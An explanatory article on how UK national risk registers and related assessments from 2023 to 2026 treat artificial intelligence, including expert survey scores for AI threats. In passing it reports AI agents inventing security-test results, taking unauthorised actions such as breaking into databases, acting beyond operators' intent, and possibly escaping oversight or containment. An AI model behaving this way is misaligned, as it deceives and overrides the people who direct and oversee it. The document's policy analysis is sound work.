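# Artificial intelligence in the UK National Risk Register: the 2023 edition and after

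## What the 2023 register is and what it says about AI

The National Risk Register is the UK government's list of serious risks that could call for an emergency response, such as floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and power cuts. The government has published it every few years since 2008. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which departments and local emergency planners use to decide what to prepare for. The 2023 edition came out on 3 August, after the government had promised to host the first global summit on AI safety. It does not list an AI emergency as a risk, so it gives no scenario or score for one. It mentions artificial intelligence only in one sentence of the foreword, part of a paragraph on long-running pressures and one box of text.

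### From a risk to a dot on the matrix

HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) covers 89 risks under nine themes: terrorism; cyber; state threats; geographic and diplomatic risks; accidents and systems failures; natural and environmental hazards; human, animal and plant health; societal risks; and conflict and instability. It is written for people who plan for emergencies or have to keep services running during them: local responders, charities, businesses (especially operators of critical infrastructure) and academics who can challenge the assessment. It is no longer aimed at households. The web page for the previous edition, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2020* (2020), offered resilience guidance for the public, but by 2023 the government provided such guidance mostly through separate campaigns, such as WeatherReady for severe weather.

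The larger change in 2023 was that officials adopted the structure, content and method of the classified assessment for the first time. For HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020), they had gathered many of the classified risks into broad groups and plotted the average position of each group, which left 38 entries on the chart. In the 2023 *Foreword*, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden (2023), wrote that information had been left out only for a specific reason, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The 2023 chart still groups some risks, so it has 63 numbered entries for the 89 risks. Cyber attacks on gas, electricity, telecoms and the health service, for instance, share a single averaged dot. Officials had finished the classified assessment in autumn 2022, a date that matters for the AI passages.

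To compile the register, officials first ask experts inside and outside government which risks to include. Each risk has an owner, the department or public body responsible for assessing it. With expert help, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible form of the risk after highly unlikely variations are excluded. The scenario for maritime pollution, for example, has 100,000 tonnes of crude oil spilling into coastal waters and fouling up to 200 km of shore. The scenarios are used for planning, and the government states explicitly that they do not predict what is most likely to happen.

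Analysts then estimate likelihood, the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years, and the estimate is based on data, modelling and expert judgement. For malicious acts, the period is two years, and analysts weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour and outrage, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combine the seven scores into one overall score. Experts then challenge the results. Officials also rate their confidence in each score, and lines extending from a risk's dot show how uncertain its position is.

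The table shows the two scales. They are independent, so a risk can score 5 on one and 1 on the other. The figures for deaths, casualties and cost are the government's example indicators.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
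| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

Both scales are roughly logarithmic. The limits for likelihood and for deaths rise fivefold from one band to the next, so a move of one square on the matrix is a large change. The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because every risk on the list is fairly unlikely.

The pandemic scenario, for example, is a respiratory disease that makes half the population ill, with no allowance for government measures or for people changing their behaviour. Of those who fall ill, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a population of about 67 million, the register's totals are some 33.5 million people ill, 1.34 million in hospital and about 840,000 dead. The pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and no other risk with the top impact score is rated as likely. One limit of the scale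 is that the top band for deaths starts just above 1,000 and has no upper bound, so a disaster killing 1,100 people would score the same as this pandemic on that measure.

Besides placing the risk on the matrix, the entry lists the capabilities a response would need (disease surveillance, contact tracing that can expand quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment, and plans for managing excess deaths) and describes how long recovery might take. A hospital or council can check its own plans against that list, but it has no such list for AI.

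### Acute and chronic risks

AI has no such entry because the government classes it as a chronic risk rather than an acute one, a distinction it first applied to the register in 2023. An acute risk is a discrete event that may need an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a biological attack. A chronic risk is a continuing challenge that erodes the economy, the community, the way of life or national security, usually over a longer time. Governments deal with chronic risks mainly by changing policy.

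The two kinds are connected, as the government's own examples show. Climate change makes floods and wildfires more frequent and more severe. Antimicrobial resistance, the ability of germs to survive the drugs meant to kill them, would make a pandemic deadlier, since more patients would die of bacterial infections that set in after the virus. All the same, the government took chronic risks out of the classified assessment and then out of the register, to keep both usable for emergency planners, and promised a separate process for them. (The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, responded that the removal made a timely and thorough assessment of chronic risks important.)

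### The three passages on AI

Dowden's foreword has the shortest of the three passages on AI. He wrote that technologies such as AI are transforming the world and bring opportunities "but also a number of risks", without naming any of those risks.

The second passage comes in the chapter on method, straight after climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government calls AI "another risk being examined", with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Its two examples are that AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation (falsehoods that people spread unknowingly and on purpose), and that "if handled improperly" it could reduce economic competitiveness. The examples do not include cyber attacks, or any accident or loss of control involving an AI system.

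The competitiveness example seems to be a worry that Britain will manage the technology badly, and it is hard to see what an emergency planner could do with it. The words "spanning chronic and acute" are more important. The government defines an acute risk as one that may need an emergency response, which is the kind the register exists to cover. So the government accepted in passing that some AI risks might belong in the register, but gave no clear example of one.

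The third passage is a box on AI systems and their capabilities. It starts with the opportunities, from faster progress in pharmaceuticals to uses across the economy, and says the Foundation Models Taskforce, a government team working on large general-purpose models, aims to speed them up. It then mentions "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about how far AI will transform things. It also cites the Integrated Review Refresh, the 2023 update of security and foreign policy, for the point that areas of strategic advantage, including AI, also bring some vulnerability.

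The rest is mostly about what the government was doing or had promised to do. It would host the safety summit, where countries, companies and researchers were to agree measures for evaluating and monitoring AI risks. Its 2021 National AI Strategy dealt with the move to an economy that makes wide use of AI. It would also set up a central risk function to identify and monitor the risks, as it had promised in its 2023 white paper on AI.

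The AI box contains no estimate of damage and does not name a specific harm. By comparison, the neighbouring box on antimicrobial resistance gives a toll of 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and almost 1.3 million worldwide, and the one on organised crime gives a cost of at least £37 billion a year. There may have been little to count in mid-2023, but a reader could not learn from the AI box what the government was worried about. The box also cannot have come in this form from the classified assessment behind the register, because officials closed that assessment in autumn 2022 and the box includes the summit pledge and the white paper, both from 2023.

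A search of the risk summaries finds no further mention of AI. The cyber scenarios for hospitals, power, banks and telecoms cover ransomware, destroyed data and hostile states, but not attackers using AI. The closest reference is a remark in the telecoms entry that states and others seek an advantage through "advanced technological capabilities". Disinformation, which the government did link to AI, has no entry of its own either, although it had one in 2020. The closest entry, on attacks on government, covers election interference but does not mention AI.

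### "Not included", and on the page all the same

The 2023 register describes four chronic risks as background in chapter 2: climate change, antimicrobial resistance, serious and organised crime, and AI. None has an entry in chapter 4, where each risk is given a scenario and a list of response needs. The government seems to have meant this when it stated, early in the document, that chronic risks "are not included in the NRR". The passage describing the four risks, about ten pages later, is more careful and states only that the chronic risks of 2020 are no longer in chapter 4.

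Still, a reader who saw only the introduction would come away with the opposite impression from one who saw only the AI box, and press reports differed in a similar way. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023), published in Civil Service World the day after the register came out, reported that chronic risks "have been dropped" and counted AI among them. Other outlets reported AI as a new addition. Hackread's *AI Flagged as “Chronic Risk” in UK Government’s Risk Register 2023 Report* said that AI had featured as a strategic risk for the first time, and Tech Monitor (2023) reported that the technology itself had never been in the register before. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, reported that AI had been "officially classed as a security threat" for the first time.

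"Officially classed" implies a formal judgement, but no risk owner had assessed AI for the register, and the AI passages do not use the term "strategic risk". Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* strayed further from the text by saying the register recognised that advanced AI could be used to launch cyber attacks on the UK, a point the AI passages do not contain. OODA Loop made the same point without attributing it to the government, which may be how the mistake spread.

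*UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (Global Government Forum, 2023) gave the most accurate account, reporting the 89 scored risks separately from four chronic risks that the government had highlighted. The Labour MP Darren Jones also described the text fairly. Tech Monitor quoted his complaint that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers "don't know what to do" about it. Readers can check the first claim against the register, and Jones could cite a box made up largely of plans in support of the second. He proposed a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track AI.

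### What the 2020 edition shows

AI featured in the register before 2023, contrary to the claim that it first appeared that year. In a section on long-term trends in the 2020 edition, HM Government wrote that artificial intelligence and quantum technologies would shift how the economy functions and how people work, that much of this change might be beneficial, and that everyone should stay aware of it. It named no dangers from AI and noted that it had not assessed the likelihood or impact of any of the trends. AI was more prominent in the 2023 edition, which gave it a box of its own among the country's chronic risks, compared with half a sentence about the future of work in 2020.

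The government made the second claim itself in 2023, when it introduced its four boxes as examples of chronic risks "previously found in the NRR". That is accurate for two of them. Antimicrobial resistance had a summary and a place on the 2020 matrix, and serious and organised crime had three places on it. The 2020 edition covered climate change at some length, but only as a trend and without a score. It mentioned AI only in the half sentence just described, so the phrase doesn't fit AI unless any mention counts as a risk "found" in the register.

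The same comparison shows that "dropped" is accurate for antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, which officials removed from the matrix, but not for climate change or AI, which were not on the 2020 matrix.

The paragraph on misinformation and competitiveness describes AI as a risk under examination that spans both acute and chronic risks, rather than as a chronic risk. The "chronic" label comes from the heading above the passage and from the introductory phrase, which does not fit AI's history. In February 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), still described AI as a chronic risk in the then-current edition of the register.

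## The government's case for assessing AI separately from emergencies

The government has published two more editions of the register since 2023, in January 2025 and July 2026, and kept AI among the chronic risks in both. The *National Risk Register 2025* gives the fullest explanation. Its reasons are spread across several pages and mostly concern chronic risks in general, but together they make a better case for leaving AI out than the passages on AI do.

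### Why officials keep chronic risks apart

The simplest reason is that emergency planners need events to plan for. A hospital can work out how it would staff its wards in the register's pandemic scenario, but not how it would staff them for "artificial intelligence", a term that covers drug discovery, exam marking and malware. In *Climate Change*, a written answer about climate tipping points, Jarvis (2025) pointed out that officials still consider longer-term trends when they review each acute risk.

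Chronic risks also need policy more than emergency response. Testing AI models, regulating their developers and retraining workers are jobs for government departments and take years.

The government argues that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes probability-based assessment less effective. Officials can usefully score the chance that a dam will collapse at least once, but AI-generated disinformation is already happening, so its chance is 100%. Most chronic risks would land in the same top band, and planners would learn nothing from the score. Impact is also hard to score, because much of the harm from AI reaches people through fraud, cyber attacks and other risks. Officials who scored AI separately could easily count the same damage twice.

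The last reason is the strongest for AI. Officials choose a representative set of risks, rather than trying to list every risk the country could face, and use it for "cause-agnostic" planning. They prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. On this view, a hospital that has lost its computer network needs the same paper records and backup systems whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware. This argument holds even for a sudden AI emergency, as long as its consequences resemble those of emergencies already in the set.

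The other three are good reasons not to give AI as a whole a single dot on the matrix, but they don't rule out an entry for a particular event involving AI. Climate change, for example, is a chronic risk, yet floods, heatwaves and wildfires all have entries.

### The 2025 edition

The edition of 16 January 2025 was the first under what the government calls a dynamic process, in which officials can reassess a risk whenever the evidence changes instead of waiting for the next full round. They made 11 notable changes to the risk summaries, including new scenarios for cyber attacks on health care and transport, but none concerned AI.

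Seventeen months later, the 2025 edition repeated the 2023 paragraph on AI almost word for word. It still described AI as "another risk being examined" and gave the same two examples of harm. The government replaced the box on AI with a table of 26 chronic risks, including "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)". The table listed disinformation separately.

The analysis behind that table was classified at the time. So although officials had done the separate assessment they had promised, for the next six months the public register contained less about AI than it had in 2023.

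### How the Chronic Risks Analysis works

The UK government published its *Chronic risks analysis* on 8 July 2025. It was the government's first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks, and it covers 26 risks under seven themes. Only 25 have a full entry, because officials were still reviewing the other, end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to anyone but the sender and recipient.

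The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed the method together. As the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes it, the work had three parts:

- **Evidence gathering.** Officials reviewed the literature on each risk, and experts from government and universities challenged their drafts.
- **Futures work.** Officials took possible developments from existing government scenarios. Where none existed, they held workshops to generate them.
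- **Impact mapping.** They traced which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another, then used the links to build scenarios against which policymakers could test their plans.

The result has no scores for likelihood or impact, so a reader can't tell whether the government considers AI a bigger or smaller problem than antimicrobial resistance. Each entry does list "example mitigations", but the government warns that these may not represent current policy.

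Instead of scores, the government offers a method for thinking through combinations of risks. Organisations are supposed to pick several chronic risks, write a short scenario in which they interact, follow its effects from one year ahead to twenty or more, and then decide what to change. The government's worked example involves AI. Ransomware designed with AI makes cyber attacks more frequent and more severe, and firms try to hire more defenders, but there are too few skilled people, so many firms stay exposed. A five-point score could not convey that chain of causes, and a company could learn something from working through it. An emergency planner would still want to know how many firms would be exposed, for how long, and what help they would need.

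### The entry on AI

In its four-page AI entry, the UK government defines AI as machines performing cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and decision-making, and focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It expects large economic benefits but also describes "enduring challenges": progress that outpaces safety measures, misuse, and disruption to society and the economy.

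The section on current evidence covers biased outputs, data poisoning (in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data), privacy, copyright, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses, a smaller tax base, global inequality and energy use. Its one headline figure is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which would be an eightfold to sixteenfold rise each year. The figure comes from a 2023 government review, and much of the other evidence in the entry is equally old.

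The government picks out three vulnerabilities from this long list. Biased data could make AI especially harmful to already disadvantaged groups. Jobs with repetitive tasks, for instance in finance and insurance, are easy to automate. Progress in AI could also raise the risk of cyber attacks and let less skilled attackers take part.

The mitigations the entry lists are all institutions. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and advises ministers. The NHS AI Lab brought together health providers, academics and technology companies. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in 2024, is a partnership of universities, intelligence agencies and industry. None of these is an emergency plan, which is consistent with the theory that chronic risks need policy. But the entry names no department as responsible for AI risk overall, although the science department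 keeps an internal register of AI risks.

The government suggests that in the near future, AI-enabled disinformation could deepen mistrust of government and the media, and easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could strengthen less sophisticated attackers. It is unsure how many jobs AI will displace or create in the longer term, and it raises the possibility of an arms race that would make global agreement on misuse harder.

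The entry ends with a map of connections to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of large technology companies, and harm to vulnerable people. AI could help criminal gangs avoid detection, for example, or automate fraud so that it reaches more victims. The other two are acute. AI could be used to orchestrate more sophisticated cyber attacks, and frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons".

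That last link is a single line on a diagram, with no estimate of how likely it is or how much AI would add to what a capable attacker could already do. Still, it is a large change from 2023, when the AI passages mentioned neither weapons nor cyber attacks. In all seven links, AI makes another risk worse or more likely, and none involves an AI system causing an emergency without a person intending harm.

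The entry doesn't mention loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It comes closest in its remark about progress outpacing safety measures. The closing chapter on how the 26 risks interact doesn't mention loss of control either. There the government says state threats have the most direct links to other risks, and refers to AI mainly as a technology with both benefits and dangers. It gives an example of a benefit, that AI and engineering biology could together produce new vaccines.

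Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, each wrote a foreword. McFadden called the analysis a snapshot and promised a new one before the end of the Parliament, which can last until 2029. This is a weakness of the arrangement for AI, which changes faster than almost anything else on either list. Its entry may go four years without an update, while officials can now update the entries for wildfires and rail accidents whenever they need to.

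### The 2026 edition

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026, with a short guide for new readers. Darren Jones, the MP who had complained in 2023 that AI was "barely mentioned", presented the update to Parliament as chief secretary to the prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), Jones said that AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks but also offered huge opportunities.

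AI still has no entry of its own in the National Risk Register. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists the "evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. On the same day, the Cabinet Office published *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on its resilience policy. In it, officials placed AI under longer-term challenges, described overlapping risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, and warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) could divide communities.

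The link between the two assessments did change. Whenever officials update the classified assessment or the register, risk owners must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". The department that owns the risk of a cyber attack on hospitals, for example, should have to show how AI alters that risk. This requirement is firmer than the practice described in Jarvis's answer of October 2025, in which officials were "considering" long-term trends.

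This duty is probably the government's best answer to the charge that it ignores sudden harm from AI. It gives the job to people who already know the sector and have plans they can change, and it allows AI to be considered in dozens of scenarios instead of one. But the duty covers only risks already on the list, so no risk owner has to look for emergencies that AI could cause but that resemble no existing scenario. The guide also does not require departments to publish the evidence, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how thoroughly the work is done.

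In the guide's one example of this reasoning, the UK government writes that AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, making them faster and more efficient and lowering the barrier to entry.

### The new risks and their scores

The 2026 edition has 95 risks, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The government says that seven are new, but this is hard to confirm because its two lists of new risks name eight between them. The Cabinet Office named five in its announcement: interference in the democratic process, "digital resilience failure", and cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Officials described seven in the guide. They left out cyber attacks on police systems, but added disruption to data infrastructure, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network.

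The totals imply seven new risks. The 2025 edition had 89 risks. Officials then removed one, a disruption of Russian gas supplies to Europe, and adding seven brings the total to 95. The attack on police systems and the disruption to criminal justice may be the same entry described in two ways, since an attack on the police could compromise prosecutions. There could be an eighth new risk only if officials also dropped or merged another old one.

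Five of the new risks concern digital systems. The scores for the three cyber attacks come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, and the scores for the other two come from the matrix in the government's guide.

| New risk | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack: data infrastructure | 4 (5–25%) | 3 (moderate) |
| Cyber attack: water infrastructure | 4 (5–25%) | 3 (moderate) |
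| Cyber attack: police systems | 4 (5–25%) | 3 (moderate) |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | 4 (5–25%) | 4 (significant) |
| Digital resilience failure | 4 (5–25%) | 4 (significant) |

In the water scenario, an attacker gets into the systems that control a water company's equipment and releases destructive malware. The company can no longer monitor or control its plant, and recovery could take several months. The data scenario is a sophisticated attack on one or more data centres shared by several customers, in which attackers steal customer information and intellectual property. An attack on police systems could put officers at risk and cut off intelligence, with the worst effects lasting several days. Infosecurity Magazine gave figures of up to 200 deaths and 400 casualties for these attacks. Those are the upper limits of the register's general band for an impact score of 3, not forecasts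 for a particular attack.

The entry on digital resilience failure draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Such a failure could shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems at once. Infosecurity Magazine gave its likelihood as anywhere from 1% to over 25% and its impact as moderate to catastrophic. These ranges appear to reflect the uncertainty around the central scores of 4 for both likelihood and impact. Of the new entries, this is the closest to an AI accident, because widely used software can fail without an attacker. Preparing for it would also help planners prepare for a similar failure in a widely used AI system.

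The democratic interference scenario partly covers the disinformation that the government has linked to AI since 2023. It includes the "deterioration of the online information space", along with attacks on election systems, intimidation of voters or candidates, and leaks of hacked material.

Press coverage gave AI a larger role than the government had. The Cabinet Office wrote only that it was adding the cyber risks "amid" a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI. Defence Online (2026) reported that AI was accelerating the sophistication and spread of cyber attacks, which is close to the official view. But IBTimes UK's headline, *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* (2026), presented AI as the attacker.

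One older risk moved much further than any of these. In 2025 officials gave the failure of water infrastructure an impact score of 1, the bottom of the scale. In 2026, after more analysis of the effects on essential services, they raised it to 5, the top. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, lists it and a pandemic as the most severe risks facing the country. Such a large change in eighteen months suggests that scores for acute risks can be very uncertain as well. The government publishes them anyway, presumably because a rough score that officials can correct is more useful to planners than none. The difficulty of measurement is therefore a weaker reason for leaving out a specific AI event.

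### After the 2026 edition

Three months later the government began preparing for emergencies of this kind. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, named loss of control as a risk, describing it as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including loss of control. It would also look at how to identify and report near misses.

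The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident of this kind could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding would take new expertise and capabilities. If so, planning for common consequences may not be enough, because it depends on capabilities built for other emergencies also working for this one.

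## The case for putting AI emergencies in the register

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which works on extreme risks, had argued in August 2023 that the register should cover sudden harm from AI. Its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* was mostly positive. CLTR praised the government for publishing far more of its assessment than before, for looking five years ahead instead of two when assessing accidents and natural hazards, and for planning a central team to monitor AI risks. It then listed ten areas for improvement, starting with AI.

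In a two-sentence objection, CLTR wrote that AI is missing from the acute risks, even though the government recognises that AI poses both acute and chronic risks. It cited AI's potential to worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation as examples of acute effects.

In all three examples AI makes a familiar kind of emergency worse, so they don't show that AI needs its own entry. Risk owners' new duty to show how chronic risks worsen acute ones could cover much of this. But the principle behind the objection is harder to answer, because a government that accepts that some AI risks are acute ought to say which ones and then plan for them.

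### Vulnerability, owners and the lesson of Covid-19

CLTR also asked officials to assess the country's vulnerability to each acute risk as well as its likelihood. They would check what protections exist and how well they work, whether there is a crisis plan, and how fast the harm would arrive. This matters more for AI than for most risks, because nobody has decades of data on AI accidents, as they do for risks such as floods. But an electricity company can find out now whether it could keep running with its AI systems switched off, and a minister can find out who has the authority to order that. Neither answer depends on a probability, so the government's argument that probabilities suit chronic risks badly doesn't apply. The second answer may be uncomfortable, because *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists a "power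 to stop" among the gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety.

CLTR also asked officials to consider emergencies that happen at the same time. Its example combined an attack on a NATO member, crippling cyber attacks on the electricity grid and telecoms, and the release of a biological agent in London. The example does not involve AI, but the Chronic Risks Analysis has since linked AI to both cyber attacks and biological weapons, so a combination of the two is worth planning for.

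CLTR wanted the register to name the department or team responsible for each risk, with actions and deadlines. It complained that the 2023 entries omitted most of the government's preparations, which the 2020 edition had covered in short sections. For chronic risks, it asked for an assessment that looks 15 to 25 years ahead and includes extreme outcomes. The Chronic Risks Analysis partly meets that request. Its scenario exercise runs to 20 years or more, but its AI entry leaves out loss of control.

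CLTR's comments on pandemics are also relevant to AI. It pointed out that the register's pandemic figures came from a 2011 plan for influenza, and argued that officials should supplement data on past events with an assessment of what is feasible. The 2017 register estimated that a new disease other than influenza could kill up to 100 people. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in its 2026 progress report that officials had based their worst-case scenario on influenza, and said they now consider all five routes of transmission.

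So plans for a familiar emergency can fail in an unfamiliar one of the same general type. Relying on existing cyber scenarios to cover AI carries this risk, though the comparison is imperfect because officials had many past epidemics to learn from and have no past AI disaster.

### The joint briefing with the Alan Turing Institute

In the same month, CLTR and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). The briefing called the UK "inadequately resilient" to AI risks and sorted those risks by the stage at which they arise. During design, training and testing, a model may acquire dangerous capabilities, or someone may steal it. Once it is in use, it may cause accidents or help malicious users. The last stage is the slow spread of AI through society.

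The briefing covers accidents in much more detail than CLTR's response to the register does. An AI system may malfunction when it receives an unexpected input, pursue a goal subtly different from the one its developer intended, or run in a way that nobody can properly monitor or control. Janjeva and colleagues named healthcare, transport, defence and energy production as safety-critical sectors where organisations were already using AI and accidents could occur. An emergency planner could write a scenario for an accident in any of these sectors.

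But most of their proposals were for regulation. Developers would report on their models to regulators, assess the impact of sensitive systems before release, and monitor them afterwards. The government would explore licensing and liability, and systematically record and analyse AI incidents. It would also draw "red lines" in critical infrastructure, where nobody should use autonomous agents, so that people stay in control of functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent.

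This is the kind of policy that the government says chronic risks need. Janjeva and colleagues also said that their framework did not aim to quantify or compare risks, so the briefing gives little support for plotting AI on the matrix. It does raise the question of whether the UK has such a policy. The House of Lords Library notes that the UK has no AI-specific regulation or legislation and relies on existing laws and non-binding principles. The Commons committee still counted mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in November 2026, more than three years after the briefing.

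### Loss of control and the AI risk register

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary records. His request was more specific than CLTR's. Jarvis replied on 25 February that officials keep the register's risks under review to make sure the scenarios are the most appropriate for emergency planning. He added that the science department's AI risk register covered "the full spectrum of AI risks" and included loss-of-control scenarios.

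Jarvis did not say yes or no, but the edition published that July had no such scenario. His answer also counts against the idea that AI is too diffuse for this kind of planning, because if officials have already written loss-of-control scenarios, the subject is specific enough to have them. The remaining dispute is about who gets to see the scenarios and whether anyone uses them to prepare for an emergency.

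The science department received related questions on the same day. Asked how the department defined loss of control, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that models could behave in unintended or unforeseen ways and that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously. When an MP asked whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, Narayan described the work of the AI Security Institute but did not say whether the modelling was adequate. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute.

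Little is publicly known about the AI risk register. Saqib Bhatti, then a science minister, said in February 2024 that a team called the Central AI Risk Function owned it, assessed and monitored the risks on it, and identified who in government should be responsible for each. Parallel Parliament records that when an MP then asked how many risks it contained, the department described the team's role and promised to publish the register from spring 2024. No public version seems to have followed. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to log their own AI risks and share them with the team, so the government may also have a growing record of problems with the AI it uses itself.

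It is no longer clear which department keeps the AI risk register. The science department closed in 2026, and the UK government's page on the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* states that its responsibilities went to the business department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office. CLTR's request for named owners was meant to prevent this sort of confusion.

Ministers can still use an internal list to set priorities, and departments can use it to commission research or change policy. But hospitals, councils and water companies can't use it to plan, because they can't see it.

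Without a public scenario, a water company doesn't know whether to prepare for an AI failure that lasts an hour or a month, or whether to assume that its suppliers will fail at the same time. It may plan to rely on the same few specialists as a nearby hospital. Outside researchers also can't point out mistakes in unpublished scenarios.

Some details of AI scenarios should probably stay secret, since they could help an attacker. But the government already publishes scenarios for cyber and biological attacks with the sensitive parts removed, and it could do the same for AI.

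Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a security threat. A register entry would be a smaller but more practical step, because recognition might move the subject up the political agenda but would give local planners nothing they could use in their planning.

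### An Australian attempt to score AI

Nobody outside government can check scores for scenarios they haven't seen, but an Australian charity, Good Ancestors, has tried applying the UK's method to AI. For its *AI Legislation Stress Test*, published in August 2025, it surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. They judged how likely each of five threats was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm would be, and whether existing government measures were adequate. Moderate harm meant roughly nine or more deaths, more than 18 casualties, or a cost above A$20 million (about £10 million). Good Ancestors set out the main results later that month in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government.

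Two of the threats involve AI agents. An unreliable agent tries to do what its user wants and fails, for example by inventing the results of a security test. An unauthorised action is one the user never wanted, such as breaking into confidential databases to complete market research. Open-weight misuse means removing the safeguards from a model anyone can download. Access to dangerous capabilities means AI gives more people the knowledge to carry out cyber attacks or build weapons, including biological ones. Loss of control could occur if an AI system copied itself, improved itself or got past containment.

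The table gives the percentage of experts who chose each answer. "Significant" harm starts at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and "catastrophic" harm at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

| Threat | At least 55% likely to cause moderate harm | Significant harm or worse | Catastrophic harm | Measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | not given | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
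| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |

The median expert rated unreliable agents and open-weight misuse as at least 55% likely to cause moderate harm. In The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), the researchers put the likelihood for access to dangerous capabilities at 40–50%, with 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in damage a year. Loss of control was rated less likely, at 10–20%, but its median severity was catastrophic. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) described four of the five threats as a "realistic probability" or "likely", which suggests that unauthorised actions also fall in the 40–50% range.

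The study shows that experts can answer the register's questions about AI, though they disagree widely. It is weaker evidence for the scores, because Good Ancestors campaigns for AI safety measures and British scores have to pass expert panels with independent chairs. The figures for inadequate measures apply only to Australia, which, unlike the UK, had no AI safety institute at the time.

### Does the comparison with British scores hold?

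Using the UK's assessment as a benchmark, the researchers wrote in The Strategist that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. At first sight they are right, because a 10–20% chance scores 4 for likelihood on the UK scale and more than 1,000 deaths scores 5 for impact, the same scores the register gives a pandemic.

But the two likelihoods measure different things. British officials estimate the chance of the worst-case scenario, which for the pandemic means about 840,000 deaths. The Australian experts estimated the chance of passing a threshold of about nine deaths. The cost threshold of A$20 million is even easier to pass, since one bad software update could cost a large economy more than that. It isn't surprising, then, that most experts expected unreliable agents to do that much damage within five years. The researchers' further claim, that all five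 threats exceed risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport, doesn't follow from these numbers.

A rough correction is to multiply the chance of moderate harm by the chance that such harm is catastrophic, but the published results don't include the second figure. If we use the share of experts who expected catastrophic harm from loss of control (54%) instead, the 10–20% falls to about 5–11%, which still scores 4. If only one case in four became catastrophic, the range would be 2.5–5% and the score would drop to 3. The comparison with a pandemic therefore still holds, but only by a small margin.

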